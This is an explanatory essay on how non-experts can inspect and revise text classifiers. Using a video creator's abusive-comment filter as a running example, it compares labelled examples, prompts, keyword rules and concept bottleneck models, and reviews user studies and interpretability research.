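# How non-expert users can inspect and edit a model's decision-making: concepts, examples, prompts and rules

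## What it takes to inspect and revise a model

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs, whereas an ordinary program follows steps that a programmer wrote. Such models sort email, rank social media feeds and screen comments. For a long time, people who knew what a model should do had to explain it to specialists, who then built the model. Today a non-expert user, someone who knows the task or their own preferences but has no training in machine learning or programming, can set up a working text filter in 15 minutes.

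The user gives the system a specification that defines how it should make decisions. This can be a batch of labelled examples, a written prompt, explicit rules, or a set of named concepts that the model scores and combines. The representation is the form in which people write, read and edit the specification. The model's underlying decision logic consists of the factors that affect an output and the way the model combines them. Representations differ in how much of this logic a user can see and change.

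### One preference in four forms

Suppose a woman makes videos about gun control policy, and one goes viral and attracts a flood of abusive comments. She wants a filter that removes personal attacks but keeps arguments about policy, however heated. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people with no programming experience to imagine themselves in roughly this position. They gave each person 15 minutes with each of three tools, one for labelling, one for writing rules and one for prompting. The video creator could use any of these methods, or a set of weighted concepts, which the experiment did not include.

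| Form | What the creator writes |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples | "You're a paid liar": Remove. "This bill is a disgrace": Keep. And so on, for some dozens of comments. |
| Prompt | "Remove comments that insult me or another commenter. Keep criticism of politicians or of my arguments, even when it is rude." |
| Keyword rule | Remove if the comment contains *idiot*, *moron* or *liar*, and also *you* or *you're*, unless it contains *senator*. |
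| Weighted concepts | Insult: +0.6. Aimed at someone in the discussion: +0.5. Policy argument: −0.4. Remove at a total of 0.5 or more. |

Labelling comments is a form of example-based authoring. The user marks each comment to keep or remove without stating a reason, and an algorithm looks for a pattern that separates the two groups and applies it to comments she has not seen. The labelling tool that Wang and colleagues built also selected comments for her to label next, choosing those with an estimated probability of removal near one half because her labels on them would be the most informative.

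A prompt does contain reasons. In prompt-based authoring, a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language, reads the prompt together with each comment and returns a verdict. The creator can reread her prompt at any time, but the step from prompt to verdict happens inside the model.

The keyword rule needs no learned model. The computer applies it literally, so she can trace every removal to a phrase. But literal matching also causes mistakes, such as removing "You're no liar" and letting "Go back to primary school" through.

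A concept, in the last row, is a named, human-understandable factor that a model can score for each case. Take the comment "Can you people even read a statute?" and suppose the model gives it 0.7 for insult, 0.8 for being aimed at someone in the discussion and 0.5 for policy argument. The aggregator, the part that combines the scores, is here a weighted sum:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62

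The total is above 0.5, so the comment goes.

YouTube creators already have tools similar to all four forms. YouTube's help page, *Manage your channel's moderation settings*, describes a list of blocked words. In June 2026 YouTube added a search by meaning, and Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube adds AI-powered comment filtering*, quotes the sample query "comments about my appearance". PPC Land's *YouTube's new AI comment search understands what creators mean* (2026) describes two accompanying tools, a button that finds comments similar to a chosen one and a set of suggested topics such as "Negative feedback". These newer tools only gather comments, and the creator decides what to remove. YouTube has not disclosed how it generates the topics, so a creator who clicks on one does not learn why a comment appears under it.

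### Seeing one decision, seeing the logic, changing it

When the filter removes the comment about the statute, the creator may want to know why, and also what the filter does in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish local interpretability (knowing the reasons for a specific decision) from global interpretability (knowing what patterns hold overall). The three scores and their sum give her the local answer, but she has to look at the weights for the global one. She may then notice that a full-strength insult reaches 0.6 on its own; she could not have learned this from any single removal. The filter will therefore also remove "The senator is a moron", which she meant to keep.

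Wang and colleagues measured the two kinds of understanding separately. To measure global understanding, they asked participants to rate the statement that they had a good understanding of how their classifier worked. To measure local understanding, they asked participants to explain why the filter had wrongly removed one comment and wrongly kept another. The rule tool showed the phrase that had triggered a removal and the prompt tool showed which prompt was responsible, but the labelling tool gave no explanation. Wang and colleagues left out explanations written by the language model because earlier studies had found that these can be inaccurate. They were concerned about faithfulness, or how closely what the user sees matches what the model actually does.

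A user can change a model without seeing how it decides. With labels, the creator does this by adding more labels and retraining the filter. With concepts, she has two ways to keep the statute comment up. She can decide that it is pure policy argument and raise that score from 0.5 to 1.0, which lowers the total to 0.42. This is a case correction (the technical literature calls it an intervention), and it leaves every other comment as it was. She can also make a model edit by lowering the weight on insult from 0.6 to 0.4. The statute comment's total then falls to 0.48, and it stays up, as does the comment about the senator. But the edit also affects comments she has never read. If "You read the bill like a child" scores 0.7, 1.0 and 0.8 on the three concepts, its total drops from 0.60 to 0.46, and the filter now keeps an attack she would have wanted removed.

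### Counting mistakes

To find out how well a filter matches her preference, the creator can label 100 comments herself, keep them apart from whatever she used to build the filter, and compare. Wang and colleagues' participants did this, and on average marked 35 comments for removal and 65 to keep. With those totals, one possible result looks like this:

| | She would remove | She would keep | Total |
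|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Filter keeps | 11 | 59 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Precision is the share of removed comments that deserved removal, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Recall is the share of comments deserving removal that the filter removed, here 24 of 35, or about 69%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 74%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average is, so a filter that does badly on either measure cannot have a high F1.

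Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match hers, is 83% in this table. This makes the filter look better than it is, because one that removed nothing would still score 65%. Separating precision from recall also matters because a creator who dreads deleting a fan's comment will care about precision, while one who cannot bear to read the abuse will care about recall.

### Testing whether someone understands the model

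Researchers use forward simulation to test whether the creator knows how her filter works, which none of these figures measures. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The creator would read a new comment and predict what the filter will do with it, not what she would do herself.

The test is easy to run badly. Her filter agrees with her on 83 comments in 100, so she could score 83% by giving her own opinion each time, without understanding the filter. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by balancing the test between cases the model had got right and wrong. They also kept the explained examples separate from the test items. Participants first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its behaviour on new ones. They then saw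 the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again, so any gain could be measured against their first score.

Hase and Bansal found small gains when they tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. On film reviews, participants started at about 63% correct, and no method clearly improved on that. The only clear improvement was on tables of personal data used to predict income, where LIME, which approximates the model around a single case with a short list of weighted factors, raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The study had only about four completed tests for each pairing of method and dataset, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, which is a reason for caution about any study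 that relies on people's own sense of having understood, including Wang and colleagues' study of global understanding.

A related test, counterfactual simulation, comes closer to what an editor of a model needs. The person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input, such as whether the comment would still be removed if it did not contain the word "liar". Both tests remain in use. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran the counterfactual test with 28 student volunteers. Such studies are hard to scale, so some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can bypass the explanations, so one may predict well without having gained anything from the explanation being tested.

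### How the tools developed

The idea of letting people shape models directly is older than language models. In *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), an influential early paper, Fails and Olsen proposed a loop in which the user trains a classifier, views its output and corrects it. Their tool, Crayons, was for building interfaces that respond to a camera, and its users labelled parts of an image by painting over them. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen wrote that building such interfaces was "completely beyond the skills of most interface designers". They modified standard learning algorithms to respond fast enough for someone working on a design, but users still shaped the classifier by supplying examples.

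Simard, Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft (2017), in *Machine Teaching A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems*, wanted people to be able to give a model more than labels. They described a product group's usual process, in which the owner of the problem wrote labelling guidelines, outsourced perhaps 50,000 labels, then called in a machine-learning expert and engineers, and a single round took weeks. They proposed handing the work to tens of millions of domain experts, as "teachers", who could also supply features and relations between categories, and could build complex concepts out of simpler ones. They defined machine-learning research as trying to make the learner better, and machine-teaching research as trying to make the teacher more productive. Pinhanez (2019), in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, distinguished more sharply between machines that people train with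 examples and machines that people teach with concepts.

The method in *Model Sketching* (Lam, Freitas and colleagues, 2023) let users do this in seconds. Machine-learning practitioners typed a concept such as "sarcasm", a pretrained model scored it without any training examples, and the system combined the scores into a rough working model.

The same advance in pretrained models also allowed users to skip the concepts and ask for what they want. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announces a tool that lets users of Threads, a social network, temporarily see more or less of the topics they specify. Social media users can also edit named factors. Instagram shows users a list of topics that its system has inferred from their activity and lets them change it. In 2026 it extended the list from short videos to the main feed, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram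 extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*.

### The claim and its four questions

Lam and colleagues built on concepts because they wanted users to work on the decision logic itself. They therefore ruled out black-box authoring, in which a person shapes a model through its inputs and outputs without seeing the logic between them. They counted both example-based and prompt-based authoring as black-box methods. They called concepts "an ideal representation", arguing that people can use them to revise a decision strategy and that they fit the way people prefer to break down and express what they know.

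Lam and colleagues made this claim about machine-learning practitioners at an early stage of design, and tested their tool on 17 of them, so its extension to non-expert users is a further step. It is also less secure for prompts than for labels. The creator's prompt names much the same factors as her list of concepts does. What she cannot read off it is how much each factor counts, or whether the model follows the prompt at all. Nor do concepts remove all the opacity, since in model sketching the score for a text concept comes from a prompted language model (GPT-3, in 2023). Whether the claim holds for someone like her depends on four things:

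- How people decompose what they know. The creator may recognise abuse at a glance and still be unable to name what makes it abuse. Finding and expressing those simpler pieces is the work of knowledge decomposition, and a form built on concepts suits her only if she can do it.
- Whether person and model share a concept's meaning. If she counts a sneer as an insult and the model scores sneers near zero, the weight on "insult" governs something other than what she has in mind.
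- Whether edits take effect. She needs the change she makes on the screen to produce the change she wants in the filter. There is some recent support for concepts on this point: in *IDEA* (2026), experts' edits to named factors and weights corrected 38 of 100 errors, against 12 for equivalent advice in words.
- Which form works best for untrained users. Wang and colleagues point out that people use social media in short sessions, with limited patience for demanding tasks, and that their preferences shift. A representation that lays everything open may still lose to a prompt if the prompt takes her one minute and the concepts take an hour.

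## The case for concepts

Lam and colleagues prefer concepts because people disagree about which factors should decide a case, so the person responsible for a model needs to be able to choose and change those factors. They argue that labelled examples and prompts, as black-box methods, hide the factors, while concepts show them with a number for how much each one counts.

### Why people need to reach the factors

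Some of the best evidence for the first step comes from Lam and colleagues' study. They asked 17 machine-learning practitioners to label whether a social media site should remove each of the same 40 internet memes. On 75% of the memes, at least one participant disagreed with the majority, and on 37.5%, at least a quarter did. The researchers had left out every meme that the original dataset marked as hateful to get more borderline cases, so people would probably agree more often about an ordinary sample. But borderline posts are the ones a filter needs a policy for. More data cannot settle whether a joking tone excuses an insult, so someone has to decide, and different people will decide differently.

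Labeling an example doesn't show users what the model has learned from it. Suppose a video creator marks the comment "Shut up, you clown, or I'll find you" for removal. Her label fits a filter for insults, a filter for threats and a filter for the word "clown", and she would have to test many more comments to learn which one she has built.

A prompt does name factors, so the second step needs more support there. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from emergency medicine, in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 graded simulated casualties from 1 to 4 for severity. It gave a 4 both to a girl who had no pulse and was not breathing and to a child who had a pulse, was breathing and made eye contact. Clinicians gave the second child a 2. A clinician cannot tell from the two scores alone whether the model ignored the second child's breathing or gave too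 much weight to the blood coming from the child's ears, and so does not know which part of the prompt to change.

Chopra and colleagues also watched 12 people who had used language models as evaluators at work try to correct such scores through a chat window. Each message rewrote the scoring prompt, and the model then scored every record again. One participant wanted to change a few scores, but the model redid all of them. Another wanted a broad change, but it affected very few records. A third got a different spread of scores from an identical prompt. The trial tool caused part of the trouble because it could not limit a change to the records the user had in mind.

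*IDEA* reports more controlled experiments. Qwen-3 language models of three sizes were told to ignore one factor, and the experiments measured how much that factor still affected the answer. The instruction removed between 6% and 43% of the factor's effect, depending on the model and the style of prompting, and it worked no better on the largest model than on the smallest. In *IDEA*'s own system, setting the factor's weight to zero necessarily removes the whole effect. Stronger models may well follow such an instruction more closely, but a user would still have to run a similar test to find out how closely.

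### From concept scores to a decision

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the form that most later work follows. The first part of the model, g, takes an input x and produces a list of concept scores:

c = g(x)

The second part, f, turns those scores into a decision:

y = f(c)

The complete model is therefore y = f(g(x)), where f is the aggregator, in the creator's case a weighted sum. The scores form a bottleneck because f receives nothing else, so two comments with the same scores get the same decision, however different their wording.

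Suppose the creator keeps her threshold of 0.5 but replaces her earlier concepts with three new ones:

Score = 0.6 × insult + 0.9 × threat − 0.4 × joke

Someone writes: "You have the brain of a goldfish, and the goldfish wants it back."

| Concept | Weight | Score for this comment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | +0.6 | 0.8 | +0.48 |
| Threat | +0.9 | 0.1 | +0.09 |
| Joke | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.36 |
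| Total | | | 0.21 |

The comment stays up because the joke score lowers its total below the threshold, as the last column shows. If the creator thinks that a joke doesn't excuse insults or threats, she can delete the joke concept. The insult and threat scores alone then give a total of 0.57, and the filter removes the comment.

Deleting the concept is a model edit, so it affects every other comment that contains a joke. A fan may have written "I'll kill you if you ever stop making these, you muppet", with scores of 0.4 for insult, 0.4 for threat and 0.9 for joke. The edit raises that comment's total from 0.24 to 0.60, so it disappears too. The creator could instead make a case correction by changing the goldfish comment's joke score from 0.9 to 0. That also gives 0.57 and removes the comment, but the fan's stays. However, the correction requires her to assert that the goldfish comment is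 not a joke, which is plainly false, whereas by making the edit she asserts that jokes should not count. If a tool offered only corrections, she would have to misdescribe comments to get the verdicts she wants.

She can also find problems before any comment arrives. With the original weights, a comment that scores 0.9 for threat, 0.9 for joke and nothing for insult comes to 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45, and the filter keeps it. She may be happy to let a joke soften an insult and unwilling to let it soften a threat. No choice of three weights can express this, because a plain sum subtracts the same amount for a joke whatever the joke accompanies. What she needs is an interaction, a term that multiplies two concepts together:

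Score = 0.6 × insult + 0.9 × threat − 0.4 × insult × joke

The joking threat now totals 0.81 and goes. The goldfish comment totals about 0.28 and stays.

*IDEA* included a term like this for every pair of factors. Removing these terms reduced the average accuracy of its largest version over five datasets from 78.6% to 71.0%, so real decisions do seem to depend on such combinations. But interactions make the model harder to read, because the number of pairs grows quickly, from three with three concepts to 66 with twelve. *IDEA* therefore penalised the interaction terms during fitting, which drives the weak ones to exactly zero.

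### Teaching a model its concepts

Koh and colleagues trained g to produce the concept scores, using data in which people had marked both the concepts and the final answer. One task was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale from 36,369 knee x-ray records, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

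They compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the concept values that people marked. In sequential training it learns from the scores that g actually produces, so it can adapt to g's habitual mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

error on the final answer + λ × error on the concepts

where the developer chooses λ. With a small λ, training can bend a concept like "bone spur" towards whatever improves the final grade, at some cost to its ordinary meaning.

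On the x-rays, the jointly trained model did slightly better than an ordinary network with no concept stage, with a root mean square error (a measure of the typical distance from the correct grade) of 0.418 against 0.441. On the birds it did worse, naming the wrong species 19.9% of the time against 17.5%, and independent training raised the error rate to 24.0%. Koh and colleagues had chosen tasks that suited the method, however, because radiologists and birdwatchers had already worked out which features matter. They also warned that correcting a concept score is only meaningful if the model predicts that concept accurately. A large weight on a concept doesn't show that the concept causes the outcome. For example, a model can use swelling to predict arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause it.

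Few people could mark 112 attributes on thousands of pictures. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided most of that work by starting from a network that someone had already trained. Such a network converts each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. To add the concept "stripes", the developer collects some images with stripes and some without, and finds the direction in the space of embeddings that best separates the two groups. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, reviews more than 30 methods for linking concepts to a network's internal numbers, and counts as a concept any notion that a person can describe in natural language. If e is an image's embedding and v the vector for stripes, the image's score is

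(e · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

where e · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The score grows the further the image lies in the direction of stripes. A linear model with few non-zero weights then combines the scores.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues needed only 50 pairs of images for each concept. With eight dermatological concepts, their model distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions almost as well as the original network. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original. On a test with 100 kinds of everyday objects, the 170 available concepts were not enough, and accuracy fell from the original network's 70.1% to 52.0%.

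They reduced this gap by making concepts out of words. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, places images and text in the same embedding space. The embedding of the word "stripes" can therefore serve as v without anyone collecting striped images. For the object test, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 527 concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as that a cat has whiskers, and accuracy rose to 60.0%. The method worked less well for specialist terms, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for, because CLIP represents them less reliably.

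Their other remedy was to add a second predictor that reads the full embedding and corrects errors in the concept-based predictions. This recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, bringing the object test up to 69.1%. However, part of the decision now bypasses the concepts. If the creator of a filter of this type deleted "joke", the second predictor might still respond to joking.

### The model sketching study

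Lam and colleagues built ModelSketchBook, a tool for creating concepts from words. It runs in a computational notebook, a document that mixes program code with its results. The user supplies a table of cases, preferably 40 or more, types a word or phrase and chooses the column it applies to. For text, the tool prompts GPT-3 to label each comment in a batch as, for instance, "motivational" or "not motivational". For pictures, it measures how close the image and the phrase are in CLIP's embedding space. A few seconds later, the user sees the cases sorted by score and can judge whether the scores fit their own idea of the concept. They can also join concepts with AND or OR. The tool then fits an aggregator to the user's labels, using linear regression unless they choose another method. A user without labels can set the weights by hand.

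All 17 participants had rated their experience with machine learning at one of the top two levels on a five-point scale, and they had worked with it for an average of 3.6 years. Before the session, each participant labelled the 40 memes from 0 (benign) to 1 (very problematic), with 0.5 as the point at which the site should remove a meme. Twenty of each participant's labels were for building models and 20 were for testing them. After a tutorial, participants had about half an hour to build models that matched their own judgments.

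Participants made an average of 12.2 concepts and 4.1 models each. Many of the concepts were variants of one idea, such as an image version and a text version of racism. With variants counted once, each person had 8.5 ideas on average, 5.0 of which were not on the list they wrote before starting. Participants left 4.2 of their ideas out of the model they considered their best in the end.

Many of the new ideas came from looking at errors. One participant started with profanity, then tried racism, and began to explore Islamophobia after noticing that much of the hostility in the memes was aimed at Muslims. Another built a model on racism and sex, saw that it flagged humorous posts, and then explored concepts for humour. People who cannot list all their factors in advance may still discover them by looking at a rough model's errors.

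Lam and colleagues compared each participant's best model with that person's first model and with a single GPT-3 prompt that asked whether each meme was hateful. On the 20 test memes, the best models had higher precision, recall and F1 than either alternative, but slightly worse mean absolute error (the average distance between the predicted score and the participant's own). On the 20 memes that people had used to build their models, the best models did better on every measure, and by wider margins. A model that does much better on familiar cases than on new ones is probably overfitted, meaning that it fits quirks of the cases used to build it. Overfitting is hard to avoid with so few labels, since a regression that combines eight concepts has to estimate eight weights and a constant from 20 memes. Some participants made it worse by adding very narrow concepts to fix individual mistakes.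 Scores were also low overall. Many people had marked few memes for removal, and many ended up with models that removed nothing, which gives an F1 of zero.

The comparison with the prompt was also uneven. The aggregator had learned from 20 of the participant's own labels, while the prompt contained no information about that participant, and nobody had spent half an hour improving it. The study therefore shows that a model fitted to one person's judgments can beat a generic prompt, but not that concepts would beat a prompt the same person had spent as long improving.

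A member of the research team also built models for three public tasks, with up to 500 training examples each. On film reviews, the model reached 91% accuracy, close to a specialist model's 93%. On toxic comments, rated from 0 to 4, its average error was 1.39, against 0.90 for a specialist model. On the original hateful-meme task, its AUROC was 0.584, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, while the best published system reached 0.845. These 2023 results used the 2022 version of GPT-3 and an open copy of CLIP, so they are a poor guide to what the same method could achieve now.

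### Weights that contradict their owner

Concepts can also be used to examine decisions that a person has already made. Lam and colleagues tried this with someone who posted restaurant reviews on Instagram. The reviewer named six factors in order of importance: taste, quality, presentation, vibes, service and price. The researchers turned these into concepts, scored the reviews on them and fitted a model to the reviewer's overall ratings. "Tasty" and "quality" received large positive weights, in line with the reviewer's ranking, but "presentation" and "vibes" received large negative weights. Lam and colleagues concluded that these two factors influenced the ratings less than the reviewer intended.

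If that is right, the case strongly supports using concepts, because neither old ratings nor a prompt listing the six factors would have exposed the mismatch. But a high negative weight is an odd sign of low influence, since it literally means that of two reviews with equal scores on everything else, the one with the nicer presentation gets the lower rating. That may be true of this reviewer, but regression can also produce such a weight when two concepts nearly always appear together. If "tasty" and "vibes" have almost the same score in every review, then 2 × tasty − 1 × vibes gives almost the same total as 1 × tasty, and small chance variations in the data determine which version the regression produces. Errors in the concept scores could also produce a negative weight. Users without training in regression would not know to check for these problems, so they might well see a negative weight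 on something they care about and try to correct a habit they never had.

### Experts, and black boxes inside the model

The restaurant case shows why it matters that the 17 participants were specialists, who knew what a weight was and why 20 examples are few. The study's main finding was also about a change in specialists' habits. Before using the tool, they planned their models in terms of neural networks and performance metrics, and afterwards in terms of which harms to cover. The video creator doesn't have those habits to change, but she might also find new concepts by looking at mistakes, as the participants did. Lam and colleagues and several participants suggested that people without technical training could use sketching, but nobody tested this in the study.

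The researchers traded accuracy for speed and flexibility, and they warn that using their tool to interpret or explain a model would require much more accurate concepts. This limits how much we can rely on their claim that concepts reveal decision logic. A sketch's weights accurately describe how it adds up the concept scores, but those scores come from GPT-3 or CLIP, so a sceptic can argue that the opacity has merely moved from the decision to the concepts.

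The best reply is that a small black box with a name is easier to check than a single large one. To check "threat", the creator reads 20 comments next to their threat scores and asks whether each contains a threat. Someone else could do this for her, since it requires knowing what a threat is but not what she prefers. With an undivided filter, only she can judge the verdicts, and she learns little from a wrong one about its cause. Concepts help her narrow down the cause. If the filter removes the goldfish comment and the comment's threat score is 0.9, the scoring is at fault. If all the scores look reasonable, she should look at the weights.

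She can also use the weights to decide which concept to check first. In her original formula, an error of 0.2 in the threat score moves the total by 0.18, while an equal error in the joke score moves it by 0.08. But she has to check several concepts, and their errors can add up. If all three scores are off by 0.2 and the errors push the total the same way, the total is off by 0.38, which is enough to reverse many decisions.

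This reply assumes that a concept's name describes what its score measures. GPT-3's labels for the most popular text concepts in the meme study agreed with human raters 78% of the time on average. Names can also mislead in subtler ways. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that concept scores did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that bottleneck models are prone to leakage, in which unwanted information passes through the scores. A user who reads 20 comments would catch a threat score that is often wrong, but could easily miss one that is usually right while relying on the wrong information.

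People also have to check the scores. ModelSketchBook showed users the sorted scores, yet many gave up on an idea when their first wording failed because they assumed the model could not understand it. Others chose only terms they expected the model to handle. In both cases the black-box model influenced which factors people considered, although the method was meant to leave that choice to them.

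### Concept models built with newer language models

Later systems have kept the two-part design and improved the scoring. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem close to the creator's, recognizing hate speech and replies that push back against it. Its concepts are adjectives selected by social scientists, such as "derogatory" and "defamatory". The system asks a language model whether each adjective describes the text, and uses the probability that the reply begins with "yes" as the score. This gives a graded score that is the same every time. A small neural network then combines the scores.

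They tested this on five datasets and measured macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 for each category. The concept model averaged 0.685, and the best black-box model they trained for comparison averaged 0.713. The concept model beat every language model prompted without examples on four of the five datasets. GPT-4o came much closer with five labelled examples in its prompt, averaging 0.66 and beating the concept model on two datasets. However, the concept model had the advantage of training on roughly 2,500 to 14,000 labelled texts per dataset, far more than any creator would label. Its aggregator is also harder to read than a weighted sum, because the importance of each adjective varies with the scores of the others.

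In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) make decisions with a simple aggregator, a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes ten yes-or-no features in plain language and answers them for every case. The system then shows the language model the misclassified cases and the features that contributed little, and prompts it to write replacements. On online comments sorted by emotion, for example, it replaced "Presence of exclamation marks", which fitted several emotions, with "Presence of concrete threat or aggressive action framing", which points to anger. A person without programming skills can read both features and see why the second is better.

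| Task | Ten evolved features | Same language model, direct prompt |
|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 categories) | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion (7 categories) | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2 categories) | 69.0% | 50.7% |

The table gives accuracy averaged over three test sets of 100 cases each, so the difference on emotions is too small to mean much. The other two differences are informative. Topics like sport and business need no explanation, and there the features only discarded useful information. On credit risk, the direct prompt did no better than chance because it put 77 to 85% of applicants in the "at risk" group. The features had an advantage, since the system wrote and weighted them using labelled cases, while the prompt had none. Butler and colleagues also point out that errors in answering the features carry over into the decision, which is the sceptic's objection again.

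In systems like this one, a language model chooses the factors. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an equivalent method for images, in which a language model proposes concepts for each category and CLIP scores them. This saves a great deal of work, but if people need control because they disagree about which factors should count, as the first step of the argument holds, the language model's list can only be a draft. *IDEA* compared such a draft with the views of three credit analysts. The analysts named nine factors and the language model named seven, six of which were also on the analysts' list. The model had missed the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, the state of the regional economy and the quality of any guarantor. Adding these improved accuracy by a modest 2.3%. An analyst who can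 read the list of factors, rather than only a verdict, has a fair chance of noticing that the guarantor is missing and can add it.

Developers have also started to change the bottleneck. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept stages at several layers inside a language model, whereas many earlier methods have a single stage near the output. *Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a language model that reads the concepts and their scores, so a user can add or remove a concept when the model makes a decision, without refitting anything. The creator would find this convenient, and it could handle exceptions such as joking threats without a separate term for each pair of concepts. But she could no longer calculate that deleting "joke" takes the goldfish comment from 0.21 to 0.57. She would have to delete it and see what happens, much as she would with a prompt.

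Chopra and colleagues instead made the final step more rigid. In their system, Attune, a language model compares records in pairs. The system assigns scores that fit those comparisons, then derives criteria and explicit scoring rules from the result. Users can edit the criteria and rules, drag a record to a different score or ask for changes in a chat, and the system turns each request into a constraint on the next round of scoring. In the emergency example, a clinician can open the group with a score of 3 and read that its patients have fewer than two critical features and a pulse that is neither absent nor weak. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried the system. Most of these fields require no knowledge of machine learning, so these participants are closer to non-expert users than Lam and colleagues' were. They combined the different kinds of edit easily, said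 that readable scoring logic gave them confidence, and quickly came to trust the machine-made criteria. Quick trust is useful if the criteria are accurate, but like the ratings in Hase and Bansal's study, it does not measure understanding.

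## The case for labelled examples

The video creator has to name the factors behind her judgment, or at least recognise them on a list, before she can use a concept model. She can label a comment just by knowing whether she wants it under her video, and people often know this before they can explain why. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study felt they had no overall view of which comments were alarming, and trusted an algorithm to find the pattern more than they trusted themselves to describe it. Participants mostly found it mentally demanding to turn such intuitions into rules or prompts.

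Labelling can also be done a little at a time, because each label is a single yes-or-no decision. The creator can label ten comments on the bus and ten more the next day. She also doesn't need to phrase her judgments in words the model understands. A participant who wrote prompts complained of having to change their wording to match what the AI would understand. A labeller who counts sneers as insults can mark them for removal without finding out how the model interprets "insult". If her taste changes, her new labels will reflect it even if she hasn't noticed the change. *Overview-Based Examples Selection in Mixed-Initiative Interactive Concept Learning* gives an older version of the argument: keyword searches often cannot express the distinctions people want to draw in a large dataset, but people can teach them by example.

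### How labels become a filter

In Wang and colleagues' labelling tool, a neural network first turns each comment into a vector, called an embedding. Comments with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a label on "What a moron" also affects "This guy is an idiot", even though they share no words.

A classifier known as naive Bayes then compares new vectors with those of the labelled comments. For each entry in a vector, it estimates how common such a value is among the removed comments and among the kept ones. It multiplies these estimates together as if the entries had nothing to do with each other, which is the naive part:

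removal score = share of labels that are Remove × P(entry 1 | Remove) × P(entry 2 | Remove) × …

It calculates a keep score in the same way, and the probability of removal is

removal score ÷ (removal score + keep score)

In the last step, called active learning, the tool picks comments with a probability near 0.5 for the user to label next. Labelling one of these will shift the classifier whichever label the user chooses, whereas labelling a comment at 0.98 will probably just confirm the classifier's prediction. Once the user has labelled the batch, the tool refits the classifier and picks another.

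One participant worried that the comments they removed might all happen to contain the word "Texas", and that the AI would learn to remove comments about Texas. Suppose the creator has labelled six comments. The three she removed all contain an insult and mention Texas, and the three she kept do neither. Her labels fit the rules "remove insults" and "remove anything about Texas" equally well.

To keep the arithmetic short, let the vector have only two entries, one for whether a comment mentions Texas and one for whether it contains an insult. With so few labels, a common precaution is to add two imaginary comments to each group when estimating how common a feature is, one with the feature and one without. Texas then appears in 4/5 of the removed group and 1/5 of the kept group, and so do insults. For the new comment "I grew up in Texas", the scores are

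removal: 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/5 = 0.08

keep: 1/2 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.08

so the probability of removal is exactly 0.5. "You're a moron" also comes out at 0.5. The two rules disagree about both comments, and active learning selects both for labelling.

| Labels so far | Probability of removal: Texas, no insult | Probability of removal: insult, no Texas |
|---|---|---|
| The first six | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plus "I grew up in Texas": Keep | 0.30 | 0.52 |
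| Plus "You're a moron": Remove | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Two more labels distinguish the rules, without the creator having to anticipate the problem with Texas. But this only works if the available comments include both kinds. If everyone who mentions Texas under this video is also abusive, the mistake stays hidden until the next video. Picking cases near 0.5 also misses comments that the filter is confidently wrong about. And a user with a clear criterion may be unable to express it with labels. One of Wang and colleagues' participants wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find enough of them to label.

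Active learning can also wear people out. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which people taught a robot by example. They found its constant questions annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching. When the robot asked questions only some of the time, it learned as fast and people liked it better. They liked it best when it waited for them to invite questions.

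### What a labeller can see and change

The creator can reread her labels, reverse any of them and look at the filter's predictions. But she has no "Texas" factor to delete, because a real sentence vector has hundreds of unnamed entries. Wang and colleagues' participants could not tell which labels had caused a mistake, and they had few ways to fix a particular mistake.

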